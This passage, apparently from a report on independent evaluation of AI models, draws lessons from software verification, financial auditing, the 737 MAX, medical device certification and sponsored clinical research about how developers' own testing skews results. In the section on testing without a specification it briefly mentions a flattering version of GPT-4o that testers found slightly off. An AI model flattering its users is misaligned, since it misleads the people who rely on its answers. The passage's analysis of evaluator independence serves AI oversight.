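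That calculation uses no data on what any problem cost to fix. The facility also assumed that nobody else would have noticed any of the problems before launch. If the developers had caught each one at the next stage, the same calculation would give a ratio below 3. The facility chose the assumption most favorable to itself when evaluating its own work, even though it exists because NASA does not want developers to do such evaluations themselves.

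### Comparing a new method with its rivals

Researchers who invent a computational method usually run the first comparison between it and competing methods, so they face a temptation similar to that of AI companies choosing benchmarks. Boulesteix, Lauer and Eugster (2013), in *A Plea for Neutral Comparison Studies in Computational Sciences*, looked at 55 papers that compared ways of sorting data into categories. Forty-three introduced a new method, and none of these concluded that it was worse than existing ones. Of the 12 papers that only compared existing methods, five found no clear winner.

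Part of the explanation is that journals rarely want papers about inventions that failed. But Boulesteix and colleagues also described how honest researchers could favour their own work by repeatedly adjusting a new method while looking at its results on the test data. They could also search for a bug when their own method does badly but accept the result when a rival method does.

Boulesteix and colleagues therefore called for neutral comparison studies, which meet three conditions. The paper's main purpose must be to compare methods rather than to introduce one. The authors must be reasonably neutral. And they must choose the methods, data and measures of success on rational grounds.

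In *On the optimistic performance evaluation of newly introduced bioinformatic methods*, Buchka, Hapfelmeier and colleagues (2021) measured the bias by comparing results for the same pairs of methods across papers. The methods clean up data from a chip that measures chemical marks on DNA. In the papers that introduced them, the newer method beat the older one in 18 of 19 comparisons (94.7%). In later papers by people who had developed neither, it won 64.3% of 77 comparisons, counting ties as half. When Buchka and colleagues counted each separate test within the papers, the figures were 83.2% and 61.2%.

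The new methods do seem to be better, since they won more than half of the neutral comparisons, but they won less often than in their inventors' own comparisons. Both sets of comparisons used the same pairs, which rules out the simplest innocent explanation for the difference, that the new methods are better. The figures count wins, not margins, so they can't show how much a typical inventor exaggerates. The person who extracted the data also knew which papers came from inventors and expected them to be optimistic.

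Some of the drop may come from outsiders' lack of skill. In *Explaining the optimistic performance evaluation of newly proposed methods*, Nießl, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) tested each method in two competing pairs on the study design that its rival's authors had used. Three of the four methods did worse, mainly because the data were different. The exception was NEMO, whose authors had reused the design of an earlier comparison study and so had less freedom to tailor the test. But Nießl and colleagues acknowledged that they knew the methods less well than the inventors did and might have chosen poor settings.

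In AI, an outside evaluator's lack of skill matters most when the test is for dangerous abilities. If she underrates a new statistical method, she is unfair to its inventor, but if she underrates a model's hacking ability, she may declare a dangerous model safe. Boulesteix, Wilson and Hapfelmeier (2017), in *Towards evidence-based computational statistics*, interpret neutrality as requiring a team to have roughly equal experience with every method, and concede that this is very hard to achieve. They point to one comparison of two statistical techniques by a team that included experts on both.

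### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can happen when the people checking a product understand it well but aren't independent of its maker. America's Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an airliner's design before airlines can fly it. The agency has too few engineers to check everything, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check on its behalf. At Boeing, roughly 1,500 employees approved designs, test results and safety analyses for the FAA while Boeing paid and managed them. Over the course of the project, the agency delegated most of the MAX's certification plans to the company.

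Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, a faulty reading from a single sensor led new flight-control software called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

A US House committee reported on the causes in September 2020. It found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated wrongly in a simulator, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew this, but the committee found no sign that they had told the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. An international panel of aviation regulators also found signs of undue pressure in 2019.

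The survey has no comparison group, so it can't show whether an FAA engineer would have felt less pressure. But Boeing's staff had the expertise to make good technical judgements. In 2015 one of its engineers asked whether the software was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and it later proved to be. The main problem was that staff lacked managerial and financial independence.

In December 2020, Congress passed a law requiring the FAA to approve the company's representatives individually, and a manager who interferes with their work can now face a penalty. The law also restricts what the FAA may delegate before it has reviewed a critical design feature itself. The FAA had already stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificate for each new MAX, and it let the company resume some of that work in September 2025. In 2024, an expert panel found that Boeing's reorganisation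 had left managers fewer opportunities to retaliate, though they could still do so through pay and the ranking used to decide whom to furlough.

### Testing without a specification

When a programmer and a tester disagree about the £50 order, they can read the specification or ask the shop. Sion and April could count faults because each planted change made a service break a written requirement. General AI models mostly have no such document. Developers publish principles for how their models should behave, but no one can write down the right answer to every request. OpenAI's testers felt that the flattering version of GPT-4o was slightly off, but they had no written requirement that defined how much flattery was too much.

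An AI evaluator therefore often has to choose the standard as well as the test, so a stake in the result can influence both choices. Independent evaluators may also disagree without either having made a mistake. This happened on a small scale even in Sion and April's experiment, where each service had ten written requirements. Most of the verifiers' genuinely mistaken tests demanded behaviour that the specification left open, such as accepting passwords made of characters that a computer cannot encode.

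The lessons from software engineering apply fairly directly to questions about AI models that have clear answers, such as whether a program the model wrote runs correctly or whether the model read a file outside its permitted environment. For other questions, an outsider can find behaviour that the developer never thought about, but at present the developer usually still decides whether it counts as a fault.

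## What does financial auditing show about payment and long relationships?

A company's managers write its yearly accounts, and an accounting firm, called the auditor, checks them against agreed rules. The auditor tests a sample of the transactions behind the accounts, asks banks to confirm balances, inspects stock and challenges estimates, such as how many customers will fail to pay. It then publishes an opinion on whether the accounts present the company's finances fairly.

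Investors and lenders rely on this opinion, but the company pays for it. The company pays because each shareholder would rather let somebody else buy an audit that everyone can read, and the company can pay once with money that belongs to all of them. However, managers may then influence who audits their figures and how much the auditor is paid. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that they knew of no audit market in which the audited party did not hire the auditor directly.

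### Enron and Arthur Andersen

Arthur Andersen, one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the Texan energy company Enron for 16 years. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Andersen also advised on some of the partnerships that Enron used to hide its losses and debts, charged $5.7 million for that advice, and then audited the results. When Carl Bass, one of Andersen's specialists in accounting rules, objected to Enron's methods, Enron complained and Andersen took him off its work for Enron.

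Enron admitted in November 2001 that it had overstated its profits for years, and it went bankrupt in December. Staff at its auditor, Andersen, had shredded Enron documents. In June 2002 a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice, and that August it gave up auditing public companies. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005, but by then little of the firm remained.

The partner in charge of Andersen's Enron audit had far more to lose from a quarrel with the client than the firm as a whole did. Enron's $52 million in fees was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide income of some $9 billion, but Enron was one of the Houston office's biggest clients. Auditors had long argued that no single client was worth a ruined reputation, which was more plausible for the firm than for the partner. The audit fee, the consulting, the long relationship and the pressure from the client all encouraged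 the auditors to accommodate Enron, so we can't tell from this case which influence mattered most.

### What Sarbanes-Oxley changed

Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which bars audit firms from selling their audit clients bookkeeping, financial software design and several other kinds of consulting. The lead partner must hand over a client after five years instead of seven, and must then stay away for five years instead of two. A firm also can't audit a company whose chief executive or finance chief worked on that company's audit for the firm within the past year.

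The act also created a public overseer, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which registers audit firms, inspects their work and can fine or bar them. Its money comes mainly from a levy on listed companies. Independent directors, not managers, now hire the auditor and set its fee.

The company still pays its auditor, though, and can keep the same firm indefinitely. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, testified in favour of requiring companies to change audit firms, but Congress left out that requirement. The board revived the idea in 2011 and met opposition in Congress.

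### Do auditors get worse with time?

If closeness harms objectivity, audits should deteriorate as the relationship lengthens. Much of the research points the other way.

Most of these studies judge an audit by the client's accruals, which are the differences between profit and cash. A company that sells £10 million of goods on credit in December counts the sale at once but collects the money later, and its managers have to estimate how much they will collect. Researchers work out what is normal for an industry with an equation along these lines:

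accruals = a + b × growth in sales + c × property and equipment + remainder

A large remainder, positive or negative, suggests that managers have skewed their estimates and the auditor has allowed it. The measure is noisy because a company can also have a large remainder for legitimate reasons.

Johnson, Khurana and Reynolds (2002), in *Audit-Firm Tenure and the Quality of Financial Reports*, compared clients of the six largest accounting firms and found that financial reports were worse in the second and third years of an audit relationship than in years four to eight. They found no decline at nine years or more. Singer and Zhang (2018), in *Auditor Tenure and the Timeliness of Misstatement Discovery*, list about a dozen studies with similar results, including Myers, Myers and Omer (2003), which linked longer relationships to smaller abnormal accruals. The usual explanation is that auditors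 have to learn a client's business. American audit partners told interviewers that they needed up to three years to fully understand a new client's business.

The best-known evidence of harm concerns individual partners. In *Audit partner tenure and audit quality*, Carey and Simnett (2006) studied Australia, where partners sign audit reports in their own names, before the law limited a partner's time with a client. Partners who had served a client for a long time were less likely to give a struggling company a going-concern opinion, a warning that it may not survive. The study also found some evidence that these partners' clients reported profits just above a target, but it found no link between long tenure and abnormal accruals.

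A client in trouble fears a going-concern warning, so these results may describe partners who could see the problem but were reluctant to report it. They may also describe partners who knew their clients well enough to expect them to survive. *Do Audit Partner Rotation and Tenure Influence Accruals Quality* (Biswas, Carey and Fu, 2025) suggests that the harm was limited to smaller accounting firms. The American study *Does increased Audit Partner Tenure reduce Audit Quality?* reports nearly the reverse for small clients, whose discretionary accruals were lower once a partner had served more than seven years.

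### Learning and capture

Linda DeAngelo's 1981 definition of audit quality helps explain the confusion. She defined it as the chance that an auditor both discovers a problem and reports it. Suppose a new auditor finds 60% of serious errors and reports 90% of those, exposing 54% of the total. Ten years later she knows the company well and finds 80%, but she has grown fond of the managers and reports only 68% of what she finds. She still exposes about 54%. A study that measured only the share of errors exposed would miss both her greater knowledge of the company and her loss of independence.

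Companies also choose when to change auditors, which distorts the comparison further. Imagine 100 companies whose auditors are all equally good. Twenty exaggerate their profits, quarrel with their auditors and change firms every three years. The other 80 keep honest accounts and never change. After a decade, every auditor in its first three years with a client has one with bad accounts, and every long-serving auditor has one with good accounts, so a researcher could easily conclude that auditors improve with experience.

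A low number of restatements (corrections to accounts already published) doesn't show whether a long-serving auditor is preventing errors or overlooking them, because a restatement requires both an error and someone who finds it.

Singer and Zhang avoided part of the problem by measuring how long the auditor had served before a misstatement began, which the length of the misstatement can't influence. They studied 3,465 misstatements by American companies between 2000 and 2013 and counted how many annual reports each one affected. Misstatements lasted 0.92 years on average where the auditor had served three years or less, and 1.49 years where it had served 11 or more. Longer-serving auditors tend to have larger clients, whose misstatements last longer anyway. After allowing for this and other differences, Singer and Zhang estimated that misstatements were about 9% shorter under new auditors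 than under auditors of medium tenure, and about 6% longer under long-serving auditors. The effect weakened after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act but did not disappear.

Andersen's collapse allowed a better test, because its clients had to change auditors regardless of the state of their accounts. Singer and Zhang compared 87 former Andersen clients whose misstatements began in 2000 or 2001 with 868 companies of similar size that had misstatements from the same period but kept their auditor. The former Andersen clients' misstatements lasted 2.98 years, compared with 3.43 years for the other companies'. The difference was smaller for companies that had probably followed their old Andersen team to its new employer, although Singer and Zhang had to infer this from indirect signs.

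The new auditors may simply have searched harder because Andersen was in disgrace. If so, the effect should have been greatest for clients of the Andersen offices behind the known scandals. Singer and Zhang found no significant difference for those clients, but this is a weak check because there were only about a dozen of them. It is also unclear whether the new auditors were quicker because they had no friends at the company or because they had never approved the wrong figures and could correct them without admitting a mistake of their own. The study also covers only errors that somebody eventually found, so it would miss any that a friendly auditor helped to hide for good.

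### Auditors who work nearby

Closeness can also mean physical distance, and here the evidence mostly favours auditors who are close to their clients. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2012), in *Geographic Proximity between Auditor and Client*, examined 12,439 yearly accounts of American companies from 2002 to 2005. They called an auditor local if its office was in the same metropolitan area as the client's headquarters or, in a second version, within 100 kilometres of it. Clients of local auditors had smaller abnormal accruals. The difference shrank or disappeared for companies with many divisions, which fits the explanation that local auditors benefit from better information, since an auditor near the headquarters learns little about a distant factory.

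A company with something to hide might choose a distant auditor, which would produce the same pattern. Choi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only audit offices with both local and distant clients, and the result held. Jensen, Kim and Yi (2015), in *The geography of US auditors*, also found that companies with nearby auditors had better accruals.

Francis, Golshan and Hallman (2022), in *Does Distance Matter?*, looked up where individual audit partners lived. About half were assigned to clients more than 100 kilometres from home, and audit quality was lower when the partner lived farther away. A direct flight to the client's city reduced the effect. This suggests that ease of visiting affects audit quality, since a new air route wouldn't change how honest the client is.

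Choi and colleagues found no link, however, between distance and going-concern opinions. Being near a client seems to help an auditor judge estimates, but there is no sign that it makes the auditor more willing to deliver bad news. Choi and colleagues also cite research from China in which local auditors did worse. Local governments there often had a controlling stake in both the companies and the auditors, so a local auditor often answered to the client's owner.

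### Making companies change auditors

The European Union decided in 2014 that banks, insurers and listed companies must change audit firms after ten years. Countries may extend this to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly, according to FM Magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014).

Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, studied "key audit matters", the topics the auditor found most difficult or important, in 6,103 European audit reports. These changed considerably when a new audit firm took over and only a little when a new partner did, but the new topics weren't necessarily better choices. *Empirical Evidence on Audit Quality under a Dual Mandatory Audit* examines a system in which both firms and partners must rotate. It attributes the improvement in reported earnings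 to the new partner and finds no further improvement from the new firm.

A new audit firm also lacks the old firm's knowledge of the client. Italy has required companies to change audit firms since 1975, and one of the studies that Singer and Zhang review found larger abnormal accruals there in the three years after a change. In Australia, Biswas and colleagues followed 25,756 yearly accounts from 2004 to 2023. Audit quality stayed level when a new partner from the same firm took over, but after a change of firm it started lower and improved from the second year. Large firms often have the incoming partner shadow the outgoing one, which may explain why quality stayed level when only the partner changed. Most of the Australian changes were voluntary, so the clients that switched firms may already have been different.

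South Korea has gone further by having its regulator assign a listed company's auditor for three years after the company has chosen its own for six. Kim and Kim associate the scheme with better financial reporting. A study of its first three years, *주기적 지정제도의 3년간 성과에 관한 연구*, reports that audit quality fell on average after the regulator assigned an auditor, but rose where the previous auditor had served for six years or more. This is roughly what one would expect if every new auditor starts out knowing the company less well, but only some replace an auditor that had grown too close to it. Asia Business Daily's *Excessive Corporate Burden* reports that the average audit fee rose from 125 million won in 2017 to 283 million after the reforms, though these also set standard audit hours, which contributed to the increase.

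Some of the benefit of replacing auditors may come before the replacement happens. Asia Business Daily's *Accounting Association Also Raises Need to Ease Designated Audit* reports that discretionary accruals at the affected Korean companies fell to zero in the year before the regulator intervened. Chinese audit partners demanded more corrections in their last year with a client, apparently because they didn't want a successor to find what they had missed. Italian auditors also became more cautious in their final three-year term. An auditor who knows that someone else will soon read her files has a reason to be strict while she still knows the client well.

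### The Gujarat experiment

Unlike these studies, a two-year experiment by Duflo and colleagues changed who pays the auditor. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat, where textile mills and other factories must hire an auditor to measure their air and water pollution three times a year. The rules already looked strict before the experiment. An auditor could serve a factory for at most three years in a row, needed a new certificate every two years, and could lose it for a false report.

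Factories paid a market price of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but taking and analysing the samples for a typical textile mill would have cost about 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the readings.

The experiment covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. Duflo and colleagues left 240 under the usual system and randomly chose 233 for a new one with four parts:

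- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the engineers'. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

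Towards the end, the engineers also repeated readings at a sample of factories under the usual system, without telling the auditors in advance. Duflo and colleagues could then compare the auditors' reports with the factories' actual pollution. The first two rows below cover particles in smoke, and "just under the limit" means between 75% and 100% of it.

| | Usual system | New system |
|---|---|---|
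| Auditors' readings just under the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' readings just under the limit | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |

Under the usual system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles, while the engineers found that 59% did. The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution when the factory wasn't paying them, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors volunteering for the new system.

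About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average than the comparison group, with most of the difference in water pollution. A few extremely dirty factories in the comparison group account for part of the difference, and capping their readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Only the worst polluters improved much, probably because the regulator rarely closed a factory or cut off its electricity unless its pollution was far over the limit. Duflo and colleagues tentatively valued the benefits at $7,300 per factory, against costs of $1,300.

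The experiment can't show whether the random assignment, the central fund, the higher fee or the repeat readings helped most, because every factory under the new system got all four. Duflo and colleagues doubted that the parts would work well alone. An auditor could take a higher fee and change nothing, and repeat readings would do little if factories could still choose an auditor known to be lenient. The pollution that auditors reported jumped when the bonus was added a year later, which suggests that the bonus helped, but other things could have changed at the same time.

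Much of what the new system stopped was plain fabrication, so the experiment is strong evidence that payment by the examined party can corrupt an examiner, but weaker evidence about honest people who favour a client without noticing. This kind of bias persisted in the mock lawsuits and company valuations described earlier, even when people earned a reward for accuracy. The experiment also doesn't test the effect of familiarity, because a pollution auditor spent only about three days a year at each factory.

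### From accounts to AI models

Gujarat's engineers could catch a false reading because the limit for particles was a number, 150 milligrams per cubic metre, and a second person could repeat the measurement. An outsider with access to the same version of a model could likewise rerun a random fifth of a developer's benchmarks, but there is no equivalent of accounting rules to settle judgement calls such as Anthropic's on the manipulation test. Bad accounts also tend to be exposed when a company runs out of cash, whereas a wrong estimate of a model's danger may never be exposed in a similar way.

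Auditors return to the same company every year, and many seem to need two or three visits to do the job well. METR had ten business days with Claude Mythos 5.1. An outside AI evaluator may therefore know as little as a first-year auditor but form a relationship with the developer much faster. METR evaluated Claude models four times in five months, while an auditor would take four years to complete four annual audits. If the accounting evidence is any guide, replacing an evaluator after a fixed number of models, rather than years, could remove it before it had built up much knowledge. Random assignment would also be harder to copy, because Gujarat had 42 audit firms to draw on in the first year and far fewer organisations can test the most advanced models.

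An auditor who signs a false opinion can lose her licence, and investors can sue her firm. AI evaluators mostly risk their reputations. The Andersen case suggests that this risk only weakly restrains the people closest to an important client. The factories in Gujarat had reason to respond to honest reports because the regulator could cut off their electricity. A more truthful evaluation of an AI model will have less effect if nobody outside the company can act on it.

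## What do medical devices and clinical research show about developers' own studies?

A company that makes a heart valve also produces most of the evidence that the valve is safe. It runs the laboratory tests, pays for any trial and writes the file for review. Similarly, a psychologist who invents a therapy often runs its first trials. Medicine is a useful comparison for AI because others often test the same products and treatments later, so researchers can measure how much better the developers' own results look.

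### How a device reaches the market

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device, and the evidence it requires depends on the device's risk. Makers of simple products such as bandages can usually sell them without a review. For most medium-risk devices, the maker must show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, which often takes only laboratory tests. For the riskiest devices, such as heart valves, the maker usually has to run a clinical trial. FDA staff examine the maker's file and may inspect the factory, but they rarely test the device themselves. The maker pays the FDA a fee for the review but can't choose a more lenient regulator.

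A European maker has more choice over who checks its device. All but the lowest-risk devices need a certificate from a notified body, an organisation (often a private company) that a national authority has authorised to check them. The maker chooses the notified body and pays it. In 2012, reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph invented a hip implant with faults like those of models that had already harmed patients, and found a notified body in the Czech Republic that was ready to approve it.

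The best-known failure of this system involved Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French breast implant maker whose notified body was TÜV Rheinland, a German certification company. For years PIP filled most of its implants with a cheap industrial silicone not approved for medical use. TÜV visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008, but always gave notice, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors arrived. French officials discovered it in March 2010, after surgeons reported that the implants were rupturing unusually often. About 300,000 women in 65 countries had received PIP implants. In 2013 a French court sentenced PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to four years in prison for fraud.

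TÜV's job was to check the company's design file and quality procedures, not the implants. In 2017 the European Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits or to examine devices or business records, but had to act on evidence that a device might break the rules. A Paris appeal court nevertheless found TÜV negligent in 2021.

For a decade, TÜV's inspectors read documents about a product that PIP was mostly not making. An outsider who assesses an AI model mainly from the developer's questionnaire answers also has to trust that the answers describe the real product. Because PIP lied, the case shows little about honest bias, and it doesn't prove that TÜV went easy on a paying client.

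The European Union responded with a new device law, which took full effect in May 2021. Notified bodies must now visit makers at least once a year, make a surprise visit at least once every five years and test samples of the product. A lead auditor may generally audit the same maker for only three years in a row. For some of the riskiest implants, a panel of independent experts can also examine the notified body's assessment of the clinical evidence. The maker still chooses and pays the notified body, so Europe has adopted the Gujarat experiment's surprise checks but not its random assignment or central fund. Surprise visits are a good way to find hidden silicone, but they won't reveal whether a trial was designed to favor the product.

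### A reviewer who did not design the device

American regulators have also tried to make design reviews within companies more independent. According to FDA slides, the effort grew out of a study estimating that better control of the design process might have prevented 44% of voluntary recalls between October 1983 and September 1989. Congress authorised design controls in 1990, and they took effect in 1997. They required each formal design review to include someone without direct responsibility for the stage under review.

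That person could be a colleague from the next office. The rule therefore addressed the reviewer's closeness to the design but not their stake in the outcome, since they still worked for a company that wanted to sell the device. An AI developer could easily adopt the rule by having someone who had not helped train the model take part in each review of its test results.

The requirement has since become weaker. A new regulation that took effect on 2 February 2026 adopts an international standard, ISO 13485:2016 (FDA, *Quality and Compliance (Medical Devices)*). Under the standard, design reviews must include people from the functions concerned and other specialists, but not anyone independent of the design. A summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, *FDA final rule harmonizes medical device quality system regulation with international standard*, describes independent reviewers as "no longer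 expressly required" but strongly encouraged. *FDA Town Hall* (2026), an attendee's notes on an agency briefing in January, records that the FDA still expects design review teams to decide independently. A company that lets only the designers review a design would therefore go against the FDA's expectations, but it could argue that it had followed the text of the regulation.

It is hard to say how much patients will lose, because the 44% estimate covers design controls as a whole and nobody seems to have measured how many faults the independent reviewer caught.

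### Why sponsored studies look better

Makers' studies of drugs and devices reach favourable results more often than independent studies do. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, a network that assembles medical research, Andreas Lundh and four co-authors drew on 75 papers that had compared studies with and without industry sponsorship. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored ones would. The few papers that allowed a comparison showed no difference between drugs and devices in how sponsorship affected the conclusions.

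Lundh and colleagues found no sign that companies run sloppier trials. Sponsored studies did as well as others at assigning patients at random, concealing the next assignment from the staff and keeping track of everyone. They did better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who is getting which treatment. However, their written conclusions matched their results less often.

The standard checks cover whether researchers compared the groups in a study fairly, but not whether they chose the right comparison or what happened to unpublished trials. A company can therefore pass every check and still bias the evidence in at least three ways.

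A company that sponsors a trial can choose the comparator, the treatment its product is tested against. In 2006 Stephan Heres and colleagues examined trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs with each other. The sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the trials that a manufacturer had paid for. The paper's title begins "Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine", three results that can't all be true at once. A sponsor can get a favorable result by giving the rival drug at a dose too low to work well or high enough to cause side effects.

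A company can also change which outcome a trial reports as its main one. Swaroop Vedula and colleagues used company documents from a lawsuit to check trials of gabapentin, an epilepsy drug that its makers promoted for pain and other conditions. For eight of the 12 published trials, the main outcome in the journal article differed from the one in the original plan.

Finally, a company can decide which of its trials to publish. Outsiders can check this for antidepressants because companies must register with the FDA the trials they intend to use for approval. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues followed 74 such trials of 12 drugs. The FDA had judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the 36 others, 22 never appeared, 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive, and three appeared as not positive. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) looked positive,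 while the FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 (51%) positive.

Sponsored studies could also look better for an innocent reason. Companies tend to pay for large trials once early results are promising, while academics may test treatments that are less likely to work. That might explain part of the 27%, but it can't explain three drugs that all beat each other, or 22 trials that were reported to the FDA but never published.

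### When the developer is an author

Researchers without a sponsor may still favour a particular method. Studies by a method's developers or supporters tend to report better results than other studies do, a pattern called the allegiance effect. The developers may earn royalties or training fees, but their reputations are also at stake, and they presumably invented the method because they thought it would work.

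Courts and psychiatric hospitals use scored checklists to estimate how likely someone is to commit a violent crime. Singh, Grann and Fazel (2013), in *Authorship Bias in Violence Risk Assessment?*, pooled 83 studies of nine such tools, with 30,165 participants. They measured accuracy by the diagnostic odds ratio, which is the odds that a tool flags someone who later offends, divided by the odds that it flags someone who doesn't. The ratio was 6.22 in studies that had a designer of the tool as an author and 3.08 in the rest. If a tool wrongly flags half of the people who don't offend, a ratio of 6.22 means it flags 86% of those who do, and a ratio of 3.08 means it flags 75%.

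The result is less certain than it looks, partly because designers co-wrote only ten of the 83 studies. When Singh and colleagues adjusted for the type of offence and the participants' age and ethnicity, the estimated gap did not shrink, but it was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.08, above the usual limit of 0.05). The main analysis also counted people whom a tool rated as "moderate" risk as high-risk. When the researchers counted them as low-risk instead, the estimated effect fell by more than half and could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.31).

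Some earlier research on whether authorship affects results came from people with a stake in the answer. The designers of two of the tools reanalysed the studies of their own instruments and reported that authorship made no difference. A master's student whose supervisors had designed other tools reported the same. Neither the designers nor the student formally tested the difference. None of the 25 studies with a tool's designer or translator as an author disclosed this as a conflict of interest, although six of the 16 journals asked authors to disclose conflicts.

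The gap is larger for the PHQ-9, a nine-question form that doctors use to screen patients for depression. In *Are there researcher allegiance effects in diagnostic validation studies of the PHQ-9?*, Manea, Boehnke and colleagues (2017) compared studies by the form's developers and people connected with them to independent studies. When scored by the official diagnostic criteria, the form caught 77% of the patients who had depression in the seven connected studies, but 48% in the 20 independent ones. When scored by adding up the points, it caught 87% and 76%. The form was about equally good at clearing people who did not have depression in both groups of studies.

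Manea and colleagues found other possible explanations for the gap. The connected studies more often used a careful translation, and more often gave the form and the diagnostic interview within two weeks of each other, before a patient's mood had time to change. Both practices would legitimately improve the form's results. But with the second method, fewer of the connected studies reported that whoever interpreted the form was unaware of the diagnosis, and knowing the diagnosis can bias the results in the form's favor. The gap remained when the researchers kept only studies in English or with adequate translations, and also when they kept only studies that used the same diagnostic interview. They concluded that they could neither confirm an allegiance effect nor rule one out.

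Psychotherapy trials show a smaller effect. *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy* (Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues, 2015) examined 240 trials from 30 reviews. It counted a trial as allegiant if, for example, an author had developed the therapy or trained the therapists. Effects, measured by odds ratios, were about 30% larger in allegiant trials. Allegiant and non-allegiant trials did not differ significantly in overall quality, much as in the Cochrane review of sponsorship. But in 12 of the 30 reviews the allegiant trials showed smaller effects, and for cognitive behavioural therapy, the most widely studied kind, the gap was small enough to be due to chance.

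Evaluations of school anti-bullying programmes show a similar pattern. Gaffney, Ttofi and Farrington (2021), in *Effectiveness of school‐based programs to reduce bullying perpetration and victimization*, combined 100 evaluations and rated each for the risk that the evaluators had a conflict of interest. They measured effects as odds ratios, where a value above 1 means that the programme reduced bullying.

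| Risk of a conflict of interest | Bullying others | Being bullied |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1.33 | 1.32 |
| Possible | 1.45 | 1.09 |
| Low | 1.12 | 1.13 |

The difference between high and low risk was statistically significant for both outcomes. The low-risk evaluations alone could not quite rule out that the programmes had no effect. The middle row is a reason for caution, because the "possible" group does not fall between the other two, as it should if conflicts simply inflated results. In *The Campbell Collaboration's systematic review of school-based anti-bullying interventions*, critics complained that neither the review's abstract nor its list of limitations discussed the risk of bias. A head teacher who read only the abstract would learn that the programmes "are effective", but not that the effect was weaker when the evaluators had nothing to gain.

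### Do developers bias the study or apply the method better?

All these gaps have two rival explanations, which the criminologist Manuel Eisner in 2009 called the cynical view and the high-fidelity view. The cynical view is that developers bias the study, consciously or not. The high-fidelity view is that they apply the method better, training staff thoroughly and correcting anyone who departs from the manual, so their participants actually benefit more.

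The developers of Triple P, an Australian parenting programme used in many countries, have relied partly on the second explanation. In 2012 Philip Wilson and colleagues reviewed the programme's trials and objected that people affiliated with Triple P had written nearly all of them. Triple P's founder, Matthew Sanders, and several colleagues replied that the review was badly flawed. They have also argued that somebody has to run the first trials of a new programme, and that developers are well placed to keep the quality of delivery high. This defence is reasonable, because a trial in which untrained staff improvise would be a poor test of any programme.

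In a trial in Zurich, Eisner and colleagues, who had not developed Triple P, offered the programme to parents of primary-school children. They found no consistent benefit, even among parents who attended the whole course. Attendance doesn't prove that the teaching was good, however, so poor teaching could still explain the result. Lawrence Sherman and Heather Strang also argued, in a reply to Eisner, that a sceptical outside evaluator may be biased against finding an effect. *Effectiveness of a universal health-promoting parenting program* reports that Eisner and Humphreys found larger effects for parenting and early family programmes where a conflict of interest was likely, but the difference was not significant.

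Comparing developers' studies with independent ones can't show whether a difference in findings comes from how the programme was run or how its results were measured, because developers usually do both. Researchers can separate the two explanations only when different people run the programme and measure its results.

| Who runs the programme | Who measures the result | If developers bias the study | If developers apply it better |
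|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Large effect | Large effect |
| Developer | Outsider | Small effect | Large effect |
| Outsider | Developer | Large effect | Small effect |
| Outsider | Outsider | Small effect | Small effect |

Most of the research compares only the top row with the bottom one, where both explanations predict the same result. Studies of the kind in the second row would be the most informative. The developer would train and supervise the staff, while outsiders chose the outcome measure in advance, assigned participants at random, collected the data and published whatever they found. Both explanations may be partly true, in which case these studies would show an intermediate effect.

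In the psychotherapy trials, the allegiance effect disappeared where researchers had checked that therapists delivered the therapy as intended, and was largest where they hadn't. Dragioti and colleagues took this as a sign of bias, but it fits the high-fidelity view at least as well. If developers do better only because they deliver the therapy properly, their advantage should vanish once everyone does.

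Developers' skill is less likely to explain their results with the PHQ-9, because patients usually fill in the form themselves. That leaves little for a developer to do better, apart from translating it well and arranging a good diagnostic interview. The violence-risk tools are an intermediate case, since a trained person has to score them from files or interviews. Singh and colleagues found that neither the raters' training nor their agreement with each other explained the designers' advantage, but only about a third of the samples had any report of training. The experiments on hired forensic experts showed that the side they believe they are working for can affect how they score a file.

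A buyer may not care which explanation is right. If developers apply the method better, their figures are accurate for expert use, but an ordinary clinic or school should still expect worse results.

### Medical AI on other hospitals' patients

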